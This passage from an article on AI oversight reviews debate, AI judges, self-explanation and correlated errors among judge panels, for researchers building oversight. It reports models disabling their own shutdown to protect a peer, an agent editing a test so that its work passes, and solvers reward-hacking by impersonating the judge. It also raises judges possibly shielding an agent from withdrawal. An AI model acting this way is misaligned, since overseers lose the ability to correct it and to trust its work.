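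The same problem affects a related finding about self-preservation. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs on average when a peer was present, compared with 1% without one. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were gone, its peer would "lose its partner". Fortune (2026) suggested that models may be acting because they are aware that their shutdown would harm a peer, but a model playing a loyal partner in a story could write the same reasoning.

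An overseer can reduce the risk without knowing the motive. The engineer could leave the consequences of a low score out of the judge's instructions, withhold any history between judge and agent, and apply the pass mark herself. The judge might still infer that a low score would lead the company to withdraw the agent. To test whether this affects its scores, she could have it score the same log repeatedly, sometimes with a note that a low score means withdrawal and sometimes with a note that it has no consequences. If the judge usually gave 9 with the first note and 4 with the second, and cited the edited test only with the second, she would know that it could detect the fault, but not why it had failed to report it with the first note.

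## Can debate make up for a weak or biased judge?

In the payment example, the engineer could have rewarded a second AI model for finding fault with the agent's work. That model could have pointed the judge to the log entry where the agent changed the test's expected value. The judge would then have had to read one entry instead of 4,000, and might have given a lower score. Debate is based on this idea. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do.

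### How a debate narrows a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two debaters answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which debater said the most useful true things. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

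"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement could change the judge's mind, so the debate should continue until neither debater expects another statement to change the verdict, even if the judge feels sure earlier. The debaters follow a single line of argument to its end, so they don't have to compare other things, such as the beaches.

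A single check can also settle a much larger dispute. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can't count them all but can test whether one number is prime. Alice has to say how many of her 170 are in each half of the range. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about ten rounds, she is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can test. Forty rounds would cover about a trillion numbers.

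Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. They replace the judge with a program $H$ that runs reasonably fast. If Alice gives an argument $x$ about a question $q$ and nobody replies, the program can settle only questions where it can check the whole argument by itself. If Bob can reply with $y$, Alice should win when

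$$\exists x\;\forall y:\quad H(q,x,y)=1$$

This means she has an argument $x$ that the judge still accepts after every possible reply $y$. Each further round adds another step of this kind. With enough rounds, perfect debaters could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them directly would take impossibly long. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never miss a good reply, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy.

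Their one experiment was much simpler. Two debaters tried to convince an image classifier which handwritten digit was in a picture, and the classifier could see only six of the picture's pixels. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### What the judge still has to get right

Debate makes the judge's task smaller, but the judge still has to decide the last step correctly, using evidence that can be trusted. Bob's log entry settles the matter only if neither debater could have altered the log. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin.

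In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute sketched a debate-based safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The sketch assumes "good human input", meaning roughly that the human judgments behind the training are good enough to reward honest debaters. It also makes assumptions about how well training works and about arguments with hidden flaws, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

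Random mistakes by the judge slow training but tend to average out. Systematic mistakes are worse, because a debater can learn to cause them. If the judge always accepts the excuse that a test's expected value was out of date, a dishonest debater will learn to use that excuse whenever an agent has edited a test.

Some arguments have a flaw that nobody can locate. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. Bob can tell that the conclusion is false but not which step is flawed. If he challenges one at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise the judge checks the step, finds nothing wrong and sides with Alice. The judge could decide to distrust all long arguments, but then honest debaters with long arguments would lose too.

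Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. The prime-number debate avoids the problem because Bob can count the primes himself, so he always knows which half is wrong. A real model often won't be able to tell. Theorists have proposed a version called prover-estimator debate to reduce the risk, but the experiments below all use simpler designs.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argue for different answers to a question about it. To put the judge at a disadvantage, they showed it the question, the two answers and the debate, but not the story. A tool marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, so the debaters couldn't pass off invented quotations as real.

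The comparison was with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always accepted the adviser's answer would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Making the debaters more persuasive made AI judges more accurate, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer, but the judges became less accurate when consultants were made more persuasive.

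In Khan and colleagues' study, people chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the adviser to reveal the key evidence. The judge could not tell an honest adviser with nothing to reveal from a dishonest one who was hiding a quotation, just as a reader cannot tell what a summary has omitted. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Judges in debates therefore relied less on one adviser's honesty and more on the honest debater's skill.

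These results don't establish that debate helps a judge who can see all the evidence but can't understand it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton, included mathematics, coding and logic tasks where the debaters had no hidden text to quote from. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on those tasks. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues report that debate could even leave judges less accurate than if they had answered the question themselves. This happened when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model.

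### Debate as a source of training labels

Developers can use an AI judge's verdicts as training labels, rewarding a model for each answer the judge accepts. Accepting a wrong answer then does lasting damage, because it teaches the model that the answer was good. Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate makes such labels more accurate. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge that could see the whole problem then ruled on the solution. In the comparison, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

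The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers a program could check. The measure was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
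| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

The three large gains are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In these pairings, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before.

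Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two of five critic-judge pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also became much less likely to check the answer themselves once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise what the critic had said. An overseer could test for both conditions before using debate. But five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the pairings that benefited also had the most capable models.

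Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so these tasks gave little evidence about the long narrowing process that Irving and colleagues had in mind. An engineer with a similar task could save money by asking for a single critique.

### What training does to the debaters

Debaters trained on a judge's verdicts have many chances to find its weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge supplies the rewards. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved maths problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether its final answers were right. In the main experiments, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

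Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors (reward hacking), and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments in which it impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received the share of the reward that the solver didn't. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate also kept accuracy close to its peak as training continued. This probably matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

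The judge's bias towards long arguments still caused problems. In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, but a critic may need more than that to explain a subtle error. The researchers expect debaters to exploit the judge eventually unless the rules restrain them. In the same year, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier maths problems and found that the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

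Even when Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, it learned in training to attack them, because it got no reward for agreeing. They also tested a weakened judge that couldn't reason privately and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. The critic invented quotations and wrote in capital letters, and this judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made up for much of this, and the solver's accuracy nearly matched what it had been with the normal judge and no reply.

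In a further experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they trained it to give the verdict itself. So the critic could find the truth but had trouble getting this judge to accept it.

### People who already have an opinion

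A judge may also begin the debate with a view about which side is right, and favour evidence that supports it. This tendency, called confirmation bias, could be a particular problem in oversight, because people who know that a model is usually right may stop looking for its mistakes.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and an artificial language called Lojban. Participants knew that the AI model they would consult was usually but not always right. They answered each question, discussed it with the model and could then change their answer. Half of them first read two arguments written by the model, one for each possible answer. The two arguments form a very short debate in which neither side replies to the other.

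The model's own answer was right for three of each person's four questions, so someone who always copied it would have scored 75%. People who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments made people less willing to move towards the model's answer, which helped when the model was wrong but can reduce accuracy when it is right.

Suppose a method improves people's accuracy by 15 percentage points when the model is wrong and reduces it by 5 points when the model is right. If the model is right three-quarters of the time, the overall change is

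$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times 15 - \tfrac{3}{4}\times 5 = 0$$

An overseer might still want the method, because approving a wrong answer can do far more harm than questioning a right one. But the better the model gets, the more often the extra doubt will be misplaced. Recchia and colleagues also had not planned the analysis that showed the benefit for wrong answers, so it needs repeating. In their second experiment, people checked a model's answers by searching online and became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

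Carro and colleagues tested full debates. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about scientific and technological developments, and chose the topics so that about half of the participants would begin with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028, so a change this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect). In the consultancy condition, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

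The study divided its 507 participants among five conditions, and the percentages suggest that about 90 people were in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. The debate group ended about 9 points ahead, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. Some of the debate group's gain may also be due to its low starting accuracy. People who guess between two statements are right half the time on average, but this group began well below half, so those who had guessed wrongly could have improved simply by guessing again.

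Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit transfers to related topics. Another group read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a different one. Their accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). The researchers note that this group's final accuracy was almost the same as the main debate group's, but the uncertainty around that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is too wide to show any transfer.

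Earlier work gives some support to the result for people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues divided judges into those with mainstream beliefs and those with sceptical ones. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did better than consultancy in that study too, although people's accuracy improved less than in the newer one.

### AI judges that start from a wrong belief

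Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. When these had no instructions about what to believe, most of them already knew the answers, and debate changed their accuracy in both directions:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | 1.0 |
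| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | 0.068 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 is statistically significant, and barely so. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. The clearest harm was to a very small open model, Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what guessing would score.

To create biased judges, the researchers told models to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. Debate strengthened whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 had. Its accuracy rose slightly with a true belief (91% to 93%) and fell with a false one (13% to 8%). Consultancy had the opposite effect, reducing accuracy from 92% to 75% with a true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with a false one.

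One possible reason is that a debate always includes an argument for what the judge already believes. A biased judge can accept that argument and dismiss the other. In consultancy, the judge hears only one side, and if that side disagrees with the judge, the judge has no ready-made reply. If this is right, a debate between equally fluent debaters might be a poor way to correct a strongly biased judge unless it ends in something the judge can check.

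Other models behaved differently. When assigned a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% with debate, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%, even though it was the only judge that had clearly benefited from debate without an assigned belief. The judges were told to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. Some of the differences may therefore reflect how each model balanced these two instructions, and a bias from training might respond differently to debate.

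Earlier studies also found AI judges hard to persuade. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), judges mostly kept their initial position regardless of which models debated. They weren't necessarily wrong to keep it, because the questions had no agreed answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that a judge's prior beliefs significantly affected who won debates about subjective questions.

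Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. That would explain why Khan and colleagues saw such a large improvement with AI judges that couldn't read the story. The engineer's judge is an intermediate case, because it has the whole log but may have overlooked the entry that matters.

### Advisers who are allowed to agree

A debater with the wrong answer has to keep defending it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, disagreement resolution, that lets the two advisers change their answers. Each adviser reads the other's argument, identifies the point that the dispute depends on, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After up to five turns, the judge decides.

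The tests used graduate-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them right. With weak AI judges, average accuracy was 62.1% for disagreement resolution, 57.0% when the judge was shown each adviser's separate case, and 49.2% for debate. Guessing between the two answers would have scored 50%, so debate did no better than chance on average.

The advantage of disagreement resolution over debate depended on the judge's strength. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 advising every judge, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges but was 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn something from watching two models attack each other's arguments, while a weak one gets confused.

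Disagreement resolution works for weak judges mainly because it leaves them very little to decide. The advisers reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge then accepted their answer almost every time. The judge's accuracy was therefore close to the share of questions on which the advisers agreed on the correct answer. Always following the better of the two advisers would have given an accuracy of 64.6%, slightly higher than with disagreement resolution, although an overseer may not know which adviser is better.

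The advisers' honesty is especially important because the judge almost never overrules them when they agree. Jiang and colleagues assume that both advisers are trying to find the right answer, and accept that the method would be vulnerable if one were not. For example, an adviser that wanted to protect the payment agent would only have to persuade the other adviser.

### A judge related to one of the debaters

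Suppose the payment agent defends its own work, a model from another company criticises that work, and the judge belongs to the agent's model family. *Who Judges Matters* found that, outside debates, judges gave extra support to answers from their own families. The judge in this debate might likewise favour the agent's arguments.

Khan and colleagues found no clear sign that judges favoured debaters built on the same model as themselves. That is mildly reassuring, but their judges were models such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, which are now old. The newer studies by Elasky, Kenton and Carro and their colleagues don't test for this bias, because the same model played both debaters and a judge had no reason to prefer one of them for its model family.

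To test directly whether a judge favors debaters from its own model family, a Claude debater and a GPT debater could argue each question twice, swapping sides the second time so that each defends the right answer equally often. If the Claude debater won 56% of debates with a Claude judge and 50% with judges from unrelated families, the Claude judge would have favored the Claude debater by 6 percentage points. The test should also vary which argument comes first, because Khan and colleagues found strong position biases in their AI judges. They ran every AI judgment in both orders to reduce the effect.

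Any such preference probably matters less when the debate ends in a question of fact, such as whether a log entry contains a changed value, than when the judge has to decide whether the change was reasonable.

Some ties to a judge can be useful. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating 16 versions of each argument and having another model choose the best. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was more accurate when GPT-4-Turbo also made that choice than when GPT-4-Base, an earlier related model, did. GPT-4-Turbo was probably better at predicting which arguments the judge would accept, and this helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. But both debaters had this help, and if only the agent's side could predict what its judge would accept, the judge might well become less accurate.

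### Debaters with the same blind spot

Bob can't expose a mistake that he doesn't recognise. If he is a copy of the payment agent and also thinks it acceptable to edit a failing test, he may criticise the agent's variable names and not mention the edit. Suppose the agent makes 100 mistakes and Bob doesn't recognise 70 of them. He might still win some of the debates about those 70 by raising other complaints, but he can show the judge at most 30 of the mistakes. A better judge would help only if it could find the other 70 without him.

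Elasky and colleagues' first condition for debate is that the critic must be better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. This partly addresses shared blind spots, since a critic with all of the judge's blind spots would have nothing to add. But the condition concerns the critic's average performance, so a critic could meet it even if the critic, judge and proposer all miss a particular kind of error every time.

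None of the experiments described here isolates mistakes that both debaters share. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions that the two advisers had initially answered differently, which removed every case where both had started with the same mistake. Their results still show that agreement between two models can be misleading. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 eventually agreed on a wrong answer to about 40% of the questions, even though one of them had been right at first. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

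To measure the effect of a shared blind spot, a tester could collect mistakes that both models are known to miss. She would then hold debates about those mistakes and about others that only one model misses, and compare how often the judge accepts the wrong answer in each group. Testing on mistakes in general wouldn't be enough, because the critic might easily spot most of them.

Using a critic from another developer might reduce shared blind spots, but it can make the critic less useful in training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn alongside the solver produced no better results than having no critic.

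## Is an unrelated intermediary always better?

Suppose the engineer can have one more model read the payment agent's log. A model from the agent's own family may be better at interpreting its notes and recognizing its habits, but it may also treat editing a failing test as acceptable. A model from an unrelated developer is more likely to flag the edit, but only if it can interpret the log well enough to detect it. Her choice depends on how much better the related model is at interpreting the agent's behavior, and on how many of the agent's mistakes it shares.

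### Does a model explain itself best?

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues tested whether a model can explain itself better than another model can. They fine-tuned "explainer" models to answer questions about a "target" model, and ran experiments on the target to find the right answers. (This is a different group from those behind the buffer-overflow case and *Preference Leakage*.)

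In one task, the target completes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace one of its activations with an activation from a sentence about Rome, and the explainer predicts whether the answer will change, and to what. In another, the target answers a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicts what the target would answer without the hint. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned to explain themselves and each other. The table gives the share of predictions that were completely correct.

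| Task | Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped activation | Qwen | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Swapped activation | Llama | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Removed hint | Qwen | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Removed hint | Llama | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Without this training, Qwen got only 5.0% and 8.9% right about itself on the two tasks, so being the same model isn't enough to make it a good explainer.

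Qwen may have the advantage simply because, in the hint task, a copy of Qwen can find out what Qwen would answer by answering the question itself, while Llama has to guess. The text also accounts for much of Qwen's success with swapped activations. When the researchers withheld the activation, Qwen still got 59.9% right, more than Llama got with the activation.

Another task depended more on reading the target's internals. The explainer received a direction in Llama-3.1-8B's activations and had to describe the text that triggers it, such as the names of cities. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own directions. Two close relatives, an earlier Llama of the same size and a chat version of the same model, did about as well (77.0 and 77.1), while Qwen scored 70.3. Qwen trailed Llama-3.1-8B by more on whole activations, which the explainers had not seen in training. On a separate measure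 of how well a description predicts what triggers the activation, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 and Qwen 21.1.

Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, scored only 12.6 on that measure. Its activations are longer lists of numbers, so the researchers had to add a conversion step. When they first trained this step to align the two models' activations, the score rose to 33.8. A related model therefore seems to have an advantage because it represents things in much the same way as the target, and an unrelated model can gain part of that advantage.

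*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this follows from how the models are built and isn't evidence of introspection. That is a fair objection to claims about self-awareness, but an overseer gets a better description either way. This advantage may also be why developers build translators such as the NLA from the same model the translators interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that many explainers are fine-tuned versions of the models they explain.

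### Later tests of self-explanation

Models' ordinary explanations also seem to contain some self-knowledge. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their choices. Five models then predicted each answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

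$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, the score is 0.25. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Their own explanations helped the predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. But between 5% and 15% of self-explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight ahead, citing a principle of not actively intervening, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

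*Introspective Coupling* (2026), which shares authors with the study by Li and colleagues, also found that a model explained its current behaviour better than an external explainer did. Two other groups found no consistent advantage.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from real conversations and edited the prompts to find their causes. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the function's parameters had neutral names instead of "max" and "min". The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour of each of the two models. For each target, both models trained on the same 23,944 examples, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

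Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs from the earlier one. They suggest that the self-explanation effect may be fragile, or that it needs more training data when the behaviours are so varied. The form of the answers could also matter, because a model can work out a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question in a single step but can't work out a long reply that way before answering yes or no.

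Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) found in the other study, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, that the stronger Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. They did find an own-model advantage on one task with a different pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, but they conclude that an explainer's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining itself.

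Access to a model's internals doesn't always help an outside reader either. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effects of prompt edits, sometimes with an NLA or one of two other tools that read activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. In one case, the user hadn't named a channel, but Gemma looked up "xqc" on a streaming site because it had copied that name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, which led Opus away from the right answer. Three of the paper's four authors had worked on the original NLAs, which makes the negative result more convincing.

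On this evidence, a model related to the system is clearly worth considering for translating its activations, though a capable unrelated model may be just as good at predicting what the system will do from its text.

None of these experiments had the explainer judge whether the target's behaviour was acceptable. A copy of the payment agent might correctly predict that the agent will edit any test it can't pass, and still judge that acceptable. The engineer could have a related model describe what the agent did and why, then have a model that doesn't share the agent's habits judge the behaviour. She would still have to check the description for omissions.

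### What is a second approval worth?

Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 outputs are flawed. A judge approves 20% of the flawed outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones, so it approves 20 flawed outputs and 855 sound ones. Of the 875 approved outputs, 2.3% are flawed.

The company now adds a second judge with the same two error rates and accepts only outputs that both approve. The benefit depends on how many of the first judge's 20 misses the second judge also misses:

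| Second judge | Flawed outputs accepted | Sound outputs accepted | Chance that an accepted output is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Independent of the first | 4 | 812 | 0.5% |
| Misses 70% of the first judge's misses | 14 | 812 | 1.7% |
| Repeats the first exactly | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

The calculation assumes that the two judges' false alarms are independent, except in the last row, where they are identical. When false alarms are independent, the company also loses more good work by adding a second judge, because two judges together reject 88 sound outputs, compared with 45 for one judge.

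In general, the second approval multiplies the odds that an output is flawed by a single factor:

$$\frac{\text{flawed}}{\text{sound}}\bigg|_{\text{both approve}} = \frac{\text{flawed}}{\text{sound}}\bigg|_{\text{first approves}} \times \frac{m}{1-f}$$

Here $m$ is the share of the first judge's missed flaws that the second judge also misses, and $f$ is the share of sound outputs approved by the first judge that the second rejects. The factor is 0.20/0.95 = 0.21 for the independent judge and 0.70/0.95 = 0.74 for the one that repeats 70% of the first judge's misses. A factor of 1 means the second approval adds no information.

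### How many judges is a panel worth?

Developers often try to improve on a single judge with a panel that votes. If judges make similar errors, the panel is worth fewer votes than it has members. A formula from survey sampling gives its effective size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $r$ is the average correlation between their errors. With no correlation, five judges are worth five votes, and with perfect correlation they are worth one. At $r = 0.6$ they are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise the effective size above $1/r$, which is 1.67 here. The formula measures how noisy the average vote is, so it doesn't translate directly into accuracy.

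In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied it to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.18 votes, compared with 1.96 for five of them.

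The panel was right 72.0% of the time. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but made their mistakes independently, the panel was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges chose the same answer for 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Kohli estimates that the figure would have been about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent.

People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share. This can't explain all of the errors, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Having the judges reason step by step lowered the overall figure from 2.18 to 1.94.

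Other panels have given similar results. Hossain and colleagues calculated that their ten open judges were worth 3.51 independent votes. Their three frontier judges, whose errors had a correlation of 0.56, would be worth only 1.4 by the same formula. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries in which a single model voted several times. Predictions of a jury's accuracy were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points if they assumed independent votes, but by less than 1 if they allowed for correlation. The study estimated the correlation from the juries' own votes, so the good fit is unsurprising.

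A panel worth two votes often does no better than its most accurate member alone. In Kohli's main test, the best judge scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared seven panels with their most accurate members, and no panel was clearly better.

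The engineer can identify the best judge only if she has some correct answers. Without them, a panel still protects her against picking a bad judge. Kohli's judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel scored 4.5 points higher than a judge picked at random would on average.

### Developer names are a poor guide

Judges from different companies may still make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models gave the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the smaller one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the larger one, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

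Having the same developer raised this agreement by 2.2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 6.6 on the larger one, after adjusting for other features such as accuracy. On the smaller leaderboard, agreement was about 13.5 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger one, the same difference in accuracy added only 5 points, less than a shared developer did. These models are now old, but later studies have also found that more capable models tend to make similar mistakes.

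Two models can also be related without their names showing it. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models. An undisclosed link could explain the match, but so could a fault in the leaderboard's data.

In newer panels, model family is a weak guide to which judges will make similar errors. Errors by two judges in Kohli's panel had a correlation of about 0.44 when the judges came from the same family and 0.39 when they came from different families. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel's effective size fell to 1.93.

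*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a large Qwen judge's errors were more similar to a Gemma judge's than to a smaller Qwen judge's. Using a Gemma model as an auditor did not make the results more independent. The study also replaced a judge's verdicts with those of several teams of models. The team whose errors were least like the judge's (an error consistency of 0.34) brought the largest gain, 10.0 points, and the most similar team (0.65) brought the smallest, 3.0 points. The study tested six teams and two judges, so this pattern is only suggestive.

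### Choosing a judge by its errors

To choose a second judge, the engineer needs outputs whose flaws she already knows, preferably from the same agent. She could plant some of the flaws herself. Her current judge reviews these outputs first. Each candidate then reviews the flaws that the current judge missed and a sample of the sound outputs it approved, which gives her $m$ and $f$ for that candidate.

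She needs a lot of flaws to measure this precisely. If she has 100 and her current judge misses 20, a candidate that catches 6 of those 20 has caught 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 54%. With 500 flaws and the same rates, the interval would run from 21% to 40%.

She should also calculate the correlation for flawed outputs separately. In the earlier example, where the second judge repeats 70% of the first judge's misses, the correlation between their misses on flawed outputs is 0.63. Including the sound outputs, where their errors are independent, would lower the correlation to 0.20 and make the two judges seem to be worth 1.7 votes, when they are worth only 1.2 for catching flaws.

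A low correlation isn't enough either, because a judge that decides at random makes errors that are unrelated to anyone's. A second judge that rejects 30% of outputs at random catches 30% of the first judge's misses, as many as the relative in the table, but it also rejects 30% of the sound outputs. Both $m$ and $1-f$ are 0.70, so accepted outputs are as likely to be flawed as before. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* attributes the differences it found to pairing a model that was reluctant to decide with a decisive one. Before relying on such a difference, the engineer should check whether the stricter judge recognises flaws or just rejects more work.

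An unrelated judge that is too weak to replace the current one can still be worth adding. Suppose it misses 40% of flaws, twice as many as the current judge, but its errors are independent of the current judge's and it raises no more false alarms. If it replaced the current judge, 4.5% of approved outputs would be flawed instead of 2.3%. If both judges had to approve each output, the figure would fall to 1.0%, compared with 1.7% for the more accurate related judge.

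The same stranger could do harm on a panel that decides by majority. Take one judge that is right 90% of the time and two that are right 65% of the time, all with independent errors. The majority is right if the strong judge is right and at least one weak judge agrees, or if the strong judge is wrong and both weak ones are right:

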